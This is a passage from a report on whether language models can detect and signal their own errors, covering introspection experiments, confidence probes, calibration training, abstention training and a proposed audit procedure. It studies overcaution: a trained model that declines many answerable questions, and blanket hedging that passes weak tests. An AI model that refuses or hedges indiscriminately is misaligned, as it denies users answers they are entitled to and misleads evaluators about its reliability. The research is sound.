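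The training helped with little else, and it did not consistently improve a model's predictions of which subjects it was weak in. A different kind of training, on 30,000 examples of predicting some property of the model's next response, raised Llama's accuracy at that task from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its average self-report correlation on the broader evaluations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. A model's ability to predict its response to a given prompt is apparently separate from its ability to describe how it tends to do across many prompts.

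### Signs that models have some access to themselves

That second kind of training came from an older experiment with a more favourable result. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data, would not report. One example is the claim "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model learned this from corrections during training, any other model with access to those corrections could say the same. If it is right without having had such corrections, it may have introspected.

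The researchers couldn't give one model another's complete training data, so they used examples of the other model's behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own short responses, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

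In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have kept predicting that behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises an objection to comparisons of this kind.

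That paper, from 2025, points out that two models with different training data or learning habits may differ in how well they predict a given set of outputs, without either introspecting. Testing each pair in both directions shows that the advantage doesn't simply go to the stronger model, but it doesn't rule out that every model learns its own patterns most easily.

The ability Binder and colleagues found was also narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common response. Even after fine-tuning, they couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%).

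Identifying its own errors is harder for a model than any of these tasks. A model can work out the second letter of its answer from the answer alone, but whether the answer is right depends on facts the model may not have. Binder and colleagues note that in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own and each other's knowledge, with mixed but generally positive results. Those models were about as capable as GPT-3.

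### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested what models do rather than how they describe themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model that has seen examples of how well a teammate performs is given a hard question, which it can answer or pass to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many questions right as possible. If the model has some sense of its own knowledge, it should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate. Ackerman identified those questions by asking the model separately beforehand.

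A model could also do this by passing on questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations that controlled for each question's subject, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed a significant link between what they knew and which questions they answered themselves instead of delegating to a teammate. The link was weak, at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, and few models showed it on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Models often relied on surface signs of difficulty instead, and some hardly ever delegated, even when the teammate was always right. The measure may understate what a model can detect, because a model can be sure of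 an answer and still be wrong. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the model's earlier uncertainty over the answer options, the link reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The main analysis does not fully meet the standard set by the generic baseline, because it controls for how hard questions look and how hard people find them, but not for how other AI models did on them. Most models may get some questions wrong for reasons these controls miss, and a model that had learned to recognise such questions would seem to know its own weaknesses. Adding other models' results to the controls would show how much of the 0.3 remains.

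Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is harder to pass with general knowledge. The model sees a question it answered earlier, but not the answer it gave, and learns that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Some recent models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again, though the effect was modest. None of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested accounted for the GPT models' results.

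### Predicting success before starting a task

AI agents that write software or spend money need to judge what they can do before they try. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

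In a further experiment, the researchers penalized overconfidence by offering a model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, which means that accepting every contract or declining at random earns nothing on average. If a model accepts only the half it is most confident about and solves 65% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract offered. A model that could predict its success perfectly would earn $0.50.

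Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its ability to tell which tasks it could complete did not improve. It had some of that ability from the start but gained little from it while accepting nearly every contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made roughly no profit. Even after failing half of their attempts, all the models still predicted success more than half of the time.

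The models' decisions were roughly sensible given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that those probabilities have some connection with how the models act. But this doesn't show that the probabilities reflect self-knowledge, because a model could also do better than chance by recognising tasks that most AI systems fail, and the main experiments have no generic baseline to rule this out.

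Barkan and colleagues tested whether models get better at judging their chances of success as they work on a task. They used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and asked ten models to update their confidence after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so their early advantage in telling the two apart disappeared. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

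Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the rest. Developers have since replaced the newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may behave differently.

### Asking why one might be wrong

A system that forecasts world events also has to allow for what it doesn't know. *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026) compared how often four forecasting agents considered ways they might be mistaken. Schwarz works at FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, and the company's own agent did best.

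The comparison uses the CHAMPS KNOW checklist, which *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes as a tool for training human forecasters in a tournament. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent read the written reasoning behind forecasts on 1,367 questions and ranked the checklist's ten items by prominence. Schwarz then counted how often three items ranked in the top three: imagining how the forecast could fail, considering how others would read the evidence, and allowing for events outside any trend.

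| Agent | Ways to fail | Other perspectives | Unusual events | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agent | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 7% |

Schwarz describes the sum as how often the reasoning focuses on these matters, but it overstates that frequency because a forecast with two of the items in its top three counts twice. For FutureSearch's agent, the true share is between 37.8% and 61%. The agent also writes its reasoning under headings such as "Strongest Arguments for No", so part of its lead may come from a fixed format. Schwarz says nobody knows whether this kind of reasoning causes the better forecasts.

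The count also doesn't show whether the agents named the right dangers. FutureSearch's agent gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary funding bill lasting beyond 21 November, and warned that a government shutdown might drag on to the end of the year. Congress passed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A better measure would check whether the agent's list of dangers included the actual cause of each failed forecast. It would then compare that list with one written by a different agent for the same question, since most people following American politics could have named a long shutdown.

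## Do internal signals show doubt that the words leave out, and can training bring it out?

Testers can look for a system's doubts without asking the system to describe them. One way is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which was evidence of ignorance even though none of the answers contained a hedge. Testers also use the probabilities a model assigns to its words and the patterns in its internal activity.

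### Three signals that don't depend on self-report

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can read confidence from them directly, but one answer can have many wordings that split the probability between them. Suppose a model is certain that a painter was born in Vienna but is equally likely to write "Vienna", "in Vienna" or "Vienna, Austria". Each wording gets a probability of about a third, which looks like doubt about the city.

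Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The tester asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a share p_m of the answers has meaning m, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_m ln p_m.

Suppose five answers about the painter's birthplace are "Vienna", "He was born in Vienna", "Vienna, Austria", "Graz" and "Linz". The three cities have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. Counting each wording as a different answer would give 1.61, the maximum for five answers, and overstate the doubt. If all five answers had named Vienna, semantic entropy would be zero, even if the painter was born in Prague.

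A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In a common form, it calculates

estimated chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model. The tester fits the weights w and b on answers already marked right or wrong. A probe therefore needs ground truth before anyone can use it, and weights fitted on one subject may not suit another. The choice of position also matters. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837 for probes at six positions.

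### Doubt that is present but unspoken

The same study compared these readings with Gemma's stated confidence on 1,000 trivia questions. Gemma gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but got 57.2% of the questions right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The spread of its token probabilities at the start of each answer scored 0.701, and the study's main probe scored 0.805.

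Gemma's internal activity therefore distinguished many errors that its stated percentages did not. Pramono and colleagues found the same in models that answer questions about video. The Gemma study pooled all its trivia questions, so part of the probe's score may come from recognising which topics are hard.

A tester can use such a comparison to sort confident errors. In the invented four-area example, the system made 87 unflagged errors on details of familiar subjects. Suppose the tester asks each of those questions five more times, and the answers disagree for 50 of them and agree for the other 37. In the 50 cases, the system had unstated doubt that better training might bring into its answers. Repeated asking reveals no doubt in the 37 cases, but the tester would have to check token probabilities and try a probe before concluding that there was none.

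The tester should also repeat the 203 unflagged questions in that area that the system answered correctly. If those answers disagree just as often, disagreement does not indicate error.

### Internal confidence and the decision to abstain

An internal signal that a tester can read might not influence the model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study, tested for this influence with 1,000 factual questions. GPT-4o first had to choose one of four answers to each question, then saw the same questions with an extra option to abstain. Its first-round confidence, measured from token probabilities, predicted whether it abstained in the second round about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did.

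To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence, and calculated the difference in average activity between the two sets. All 50 answers were correct, so this difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. They then added or subtracted it while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without a push, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

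This is good evidence that models act on internal confidence, but GPT-4o's abstentions were a poor guide to which questions it would get wrong. It declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it declined about 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right, for an AUROC of about 0.55. Its token probabilities did far better on a separate set of questions, with an AUROC of 0.90. The prompt may have encouraged needless caution, because it said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

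Internal confidence can be a weak guide to error. A probe of Gemma 3 27B's activity just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the model's token probabilities scored 0.62. These results don't contradict the scores above 0.8 for probes of the smaller Gemma, which used activity from the end of the answer and different questions.

### Faithful confidence in reasoning models

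Researchers call a model's wording faithful if it is as confident as the model's internal signals. This differs from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with correctness. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For each step in the reasoning, they calculated

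faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness of the wording − internal confidence|,

with both quantities between 0 and 1. A step worded at 0.9 with an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the wording, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

They measured internal confidence in three ways. The first used token probabilities, and the second combined these with the model's internal activity in a running score over the steps. For the third, they had the model continue ten times from the same point in its reasoning and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. The table shows the resampling results for two models on AIME (mathematics competition problems) and HLE (very hard expert questions). The faithfulness column gives equal weight to all parts of the range of confidence that the model showed.

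| Model and test | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Accuracy fell sharply on HLE, the harder test, but faithfulness hardly changed. A model's words can therefore match its internal confidence equally well whether most of its answers are right or almost all are wrong. Internal confidence also stayed fairly high on HLE, but it applies to single steps, and a solution can contain many sound steps and one fatal mistake.

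The faithfulness score has the same weakness as system P's perfect calibration error. If a model's internal confidence varied evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 and its wording always rated 0.8, it would score 0.95, even though readers couldn't tell from its wording which steps it doubted. Rank correlations are more informative. Over whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from resampling. Whether a model's words reflect its doubts therefore depends heavily on which internal signal the tester chooses.

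Hedging can also increase without more internal doubt. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned version's wording was less decisive (0.46, versus 0.80 for the original), but its internal confidence, by the running score, was higher (0.89 versus 0.84). The fine-tuned version had picked up the hesitations and self-corrections typical of such solutions. Prompts that asked models to express their uncertainty faithfully improved accuracy but left faithfulness about the same.

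### Errors without internal doubt

A model can also be wrong without much sign of it in any internal signal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. The association helps a model answer questions about his career, but it can also lead the model to name Chicago as his birthplace, when he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's own example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is mistaken, since he taught there.)

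The researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied on its associations with the name. They called the other errors unassociated, because the model had produced a plausible name or date that had little to do with the person. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

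The table shows how well four signals separated each type of error from right answers, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of activity at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Token probability did not help detect associated errors, and the other two internal signals did only moderately better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true.

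Wikipedia page views, a generic baseline, identified unassociated errors about as well as token probability and agreement did. Much of the doubt in those two signals may therefore just reflect the person's obscurity, which an outsider could look up.

The method itself partly creates the contrast between the two types of error. Cheang and colleagues picked out the errors that resembled right answers in one aspect of the model's processing, so some resemblance in other aspects was likely. The probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance, so these errors do differ somewhat from right answers inside the model. The study covers two small models from 2024, without the fine-tuning that chatbots get, and doesn't test stated confidence.

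Associated errors made up about 29% of the errors about the most popular group of people and about 1% of those about the least popular. This fits the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false answer about Andrej Karpathy because his name was familiar. It also suggests that internal signals may be least reliable on the subjects people ask about most.

### Internal signals as a substitute for an answer key

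Internal doubt is an imperfect sign of error, so an auditor who relies on it to avoid marking thousands of answers may miscount the errors. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. When asked the same questions repeatedly, it gives conflicting answers to 120 of the questions it got wrong and 50 of those it got right. An auditor who had no answer key and treated these conflicts as errors would count 170, missing 80 wrong answers and including 50 right ones.

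If the system hedges on exactly those 170 answers, the auditor will report that it flagged every error, when it actually flagged 120 of 200, or 60%. The report leaves out the other 80 errors because the system repeats them consistently. A system will do better in such an audit the more closely its words match its internal confidence, no matter how often that confidence is misplaced.

A probe fitted on real errors is better but has a similar weakness. In one of Cheang and colleagues' tests, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, at the same threshold, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. A probe fitted mostly on errors about obscure people could make a system look safest on famous people.

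The auditor can still save work by using internal signals to find answers that are probably wrong, but also has to mark a random sample of the answers that show no internal doubt. If a sample of 100 of the example's 830 consistent answers contains 10 errors, all 830 probably contain about 80.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Where doubt is present but unspoken, a developer can try to train the model to express it. An ordinary reward of one point for a right answer takes no account of the confidence the model states. One remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty:

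reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating c = p. It then earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday, it loses 0.71 points on average by stating 95% confidence and gains 0.01 by stating 10%. The Brier penalty alone would not be enough, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

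No reward can make a model express information it doesn't have. If nothing inside the invented system distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones on details of familiar subjects, the best it can do is state 70%, its accuracy in that area, for every answer. This would at least warn users about the area, but AUROC within it would remain at 0.5. Wang and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-8B, where training with a Brier penalty improved calibration but not discrimination.

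Training a model to abstain has the same limit. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of those it had previously got right, so it was no better than chance at catching associated errors. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

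### Abstain-R1 and blanket refusal

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained the small model Qwen2.5 3B to abstain on questions that nobody can answer as worded. One such question asks for the value of x² + y without saying what y is. They first fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 worked examples and then used these rewards, along with a point for the correct format:

- on an unanswerable question, 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing
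- on an answerable question, 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

They also trained a version without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. The table's difference column is the share of unanswerable questions declined minus the share of answerable questions declined, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Difference | Answerable, right |
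|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.2 | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 10.9% | 47.5 | 77.8% |

The version without the penalty would come first on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, because it declined more of both answerable and unanswerable questions. Asking for explanations doesn't expose the problem, because this version also correctly explained what was missing for 63.8% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for Abstain-R1. In the difference column, a model that declines everything scores zero, and Abstain-R1 is almost level with DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model without this training.

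SelfAware, the 2023 set of questions with obvious gaps, is an even weaker test when scored only on unanswerable questions. The untrained Qwen model declined 82.3% of them and DeepSeek-V3 declined 72.1%, although the table shows that Qwen was much worse at telling the two sorts of question apart.

Blanket hedging can pass a weak test in the same way. A system that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer about medicine flags all its medical errors, and a test can detect this habit only by measuring the share of correct medical answers that the system also flags.

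Abstain-R1's rewards also don't train a model to flag its own ignorance. On an answerable question, a wrong answer carries no penalty and "I don't know" loses a point, so the model does best by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Liang and colleagues improved behaviour on defective questions, as they intended. But Ren and colleagues found that defects in a question are easier to detect than gaps in knowledge, and better handling of defective questions is little evidence that a model has improved at flagging its ignorance.

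### A failed attempt with Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to express its unspoken doubt as a percentage. The plan, including the conditions for giving up, was public before the evaluation began. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The paper calls this number self-consistency, but it counts right answers rather than matching ones, so it requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent and still get a target of 5%.

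The plan limited training to the 1,107 questions where Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. Most of these questions had a target confidence of 95%, so Gemma learned to state high confidence almost every time. On new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The plan called for stopping after such a result.

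An unplanned second attempt used all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. With the same targets in random order, AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. Gemma now stated either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer, and was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% at 95%. It was still overconfident when it stated 95%, but it stated 5% for about 77% of its errors and 22% of its right answers.

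However, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, possibly because the training set now included 893 wrong answers for Gemma to copy. AUROC also improved less on the academic subjects of MMLU, which were not part of the training, rising only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results need replication because they come from a single training run on one small model, with a change made after the planned version had failed.

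### What transfers to new topics

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers an explanation of why such gains shrink on new subjects. The researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, predictions read from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with it. Some of the gain may come from the switch from words to a probe.

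They then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or merely consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88, but its probability of choosing the right option is only 0.01. A model that judges itself by consistency will be confident and wrong.

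On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic questions, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on questions about science or medicine.

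Yax and colleagues think the models learned early in training to detect how concentrated their own answers were, which works on any subject. They think the models later learned how well they did on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, and that this helped only on similar questions. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on the models' own records, with similarly narrow effects.

Distance from the training topics may be only part of the explanation. Arithmetic was the only subject in which the models' predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency across a whole test set, and you can largely tell how hard a sum is from its numbers. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved closer to consistency as the questions became less like the training data (r = 0.49), but questions at different distances also came from different subjects. The models were small and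 answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may learn something else.

If the explanation is right, developers can teach a model to recognise its consistent errors on topics where they have marked its answers as right or wrong. On other topics, the model's trained confidence will mostly give a tester the same information as semantic entropy, and will be high for a wrong answer the model gives every time.

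## How would one audit a single system from start to finish?

Trained confidence may reveal only how consistent a system is, so an auditor must still compare its flags with graded answers in the subjects people will ask it about. The seven steps below combine controls that researchers have published separately. They are not an established standard, and official guidance covers only parts of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on preliminary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) and on a broader framework in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside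 auditors. That guidance doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results, both of which this audit requires.

### Step 1: define the use and draw questions from it

The auditor first writes down who will use the system, for what, and in what form (with or without web search, for example). The auditor should then draw questions at random from real use, such as a year of enquiries to a public helpline with personal details removed. Before seeing any answers, the auditor divides the questions into areas and writes a rule for what belongs in each. A random draw may contain few questions from a rare area, so the auditor adds a second draw with a fixed number from each area. Overall figures should weight each area by its share of real use.

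Real questions can be hard to get. The Open Data Institute, for example, generated the questions for its test on public services from government web pages. A test built this way will miss anything people ask about that the pages don't cover. Blandfort and Pawar found another reason to prefer real questions when they generated scenarios to resemble those in their nine evaluations. On average, the models' behaviour in the generated scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with their behaviour in the real evaluations. For accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.01.

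### Step 2: record the system's own list of weak areas

Before showing the system any test questions, the auditor asks it where it tends to be wrong, wording the question in several ways. The auditor might ask what kinds of questions it gets wrong, which of its answers a user should check, or which of two subjects it knows less about. The auditor asks each version several times, using a new conversation each time, and counts how often each area comes up. The auditor then does the same with questions about AI systems in general.

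The order matters because a system with memory across conversations could take hints from the test questions. An auditor who already knew the errors could also pick the wording that made the system look best or worst. For the same reason, the auditor should at this point write down the rules for interpreting the results, as Blandfort and Pawar did with their predictions.

### Step 3: measure how easy each area is to name

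Anthropologists use a method called freelisting to learn what comes to people's minds on a subject. They ask people to name everything they can think of and count how often each item appears. Here, the auditor asks people who haven't seen any test results to list the kinds of question on which an AI chatbot is likely to be wrong, and puts the same request to several other AI systems. Two assistants who don't know the error rates then match the entries to the areas. The simplest measure is

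ease of naming = lists that include the area / all lists.

A finer measure, called Smith's S, also accounts for position. An area ranked r on a list of L entries scores (L − r + 1)/L, so the second of five entries scores 0.8. An area missing from a list scores zero, and the auditor averages each area's scores over all lists.

People should list as many areas as they can, because a limit of three would make all but the most obvious seem hard to name. The auditor should report people's lists separately from those of AI systems, which learn from much of the same text, so ten of them may produce nearly the same list.

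Some entries will be vague. "Obscure facts", for example, may or may not include details of familiar subjects. The auditor can test this by asking a third person to pick out the questions the entry covers.

These scores have sampling error too. Suppose 28 of 40 lists include medical advice and 2 of 40 include details of familiar subjects. The 95% intervals are 55% to 82% and 1% to 17%, so 40 lists are enough to separate these two areas but not to rank areas with similar scores. For scores based on position, *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores* (Major-Smith and Purzycki) recommends resampling the respondents many times to see how much the scores vary.

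### How many questions each area needs

The precision of the share of errors flagged depends on the number of errors, not the number of questions. To estimate this share to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

errors = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the true share. The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest number. For a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. Dividing by the error rate gives the number of questions. The table does this for the invented system with four areas.

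| Area | Error rate | Questions for ±10 points | Questions for ±20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | 70% | 137 | 34 |
| Medical advice | 5% | 1,920 | 480 |
| Details of familiar subjects | 30% | 320 | 80 |
| Everything else | 5% | 1,920 | 480 |
| Total | | 4,297 | 1,074 |

The areas where the system does well take most of the work. Accepting a margin twice as wide cuts the total by three quarters.

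Fewer errors are enough when the system flags almost none of them. In the invented example, it flagged 3 of its 90 errors on details of familiar subjects. The Wilson interval suits small counts like this. If p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 out of 90, the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives −0.4% to 7.0%, which includes impossible negative values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. No formula helps much when the numbers are very small. The statistics program presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges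 and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives no results for fewer than 15 items, so the invented system's ten medical errors would be too few.

These figures assume that the questions are independent of each other. Five questions about the same person are not, because a system that knows little about the person may miss all five. If each source supplies m questions and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1, the sample is worth only about

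n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 320 questions about 64 people, five for each, and a ρ of 0.2, this comes to 178.

Qiu (2026) measured the loss in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by testing a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the model's score between sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The simple formula underestimated this increase by 13% to 21% because it ignores the limited supply of templates. Qiu studied accuracy, not flags, so an auditor would have to estimate ρ for flags from a pilot test.

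Asking the same questions every day, as Full Fact did, shows how consistent a system is but doesn't make the sample larger. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions like them. An auditor usually wants to estimate the latter, which requires a wider interval because another draw would have produced different questions.

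### Step 4: collect the answers and mark them blind to the flags

The auditor should test the system through the same app and with the same settings that its users have. The auditor first records any hedges and abstentions, then asks for a confidence percentage, so that the request can't change the answer. When the system abstains, the auditor asks again and requires an answer, as in the test for the Refusal Index, to find out whether the system would have been wrong.

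One assistant then removes all expressions of doubt from the answers, and another checks the remaining claims against ground truth. Removing the doubt matters most when an AI model does the marking. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the AI judges it tested marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while human judges went by whether the answer was correct. This bias can make worthless flags look useful. The invented system flagged ten answers about details of familiar subjects, and three were wrong, the same 30% error rate as for unflagged answers. If a judge also failed three of the seven correct answers because of their hedges, the error rate for flagged answers would appear to be 60%.

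Removing the hedges doesn't fix an AI judge's other errors. Arawjo gives an example in which a judge's agreement with people counted as "substantial", yet its marks would have led a researcher to publish a false finding. The remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the answers as well and use their marks to correct the judge's. In its simplest form,

corrected error rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample.

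Suppose the judge fails 20% of all answers, but on the sample that people also graded, it fails 18% and they fail 25%. The judge's rate on the sample is 7 points too low, so the corrected rate for all answers is 27%. The auditor should make this correction separately for flagged and unflagged answers, in case the judge's error differs between the two.

The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the correct intervals there would be roughly two to three times as wide.

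### Step 5: compare the flags with the errors

The table applies this step to the invented system. The share of lists that name each area is also invented. For "everything else", that share is for the subject within it that people listed most often. The last column gives a 95% interval for the share of errors flagged minus the share of right answers flagged, calculated with Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two shares.

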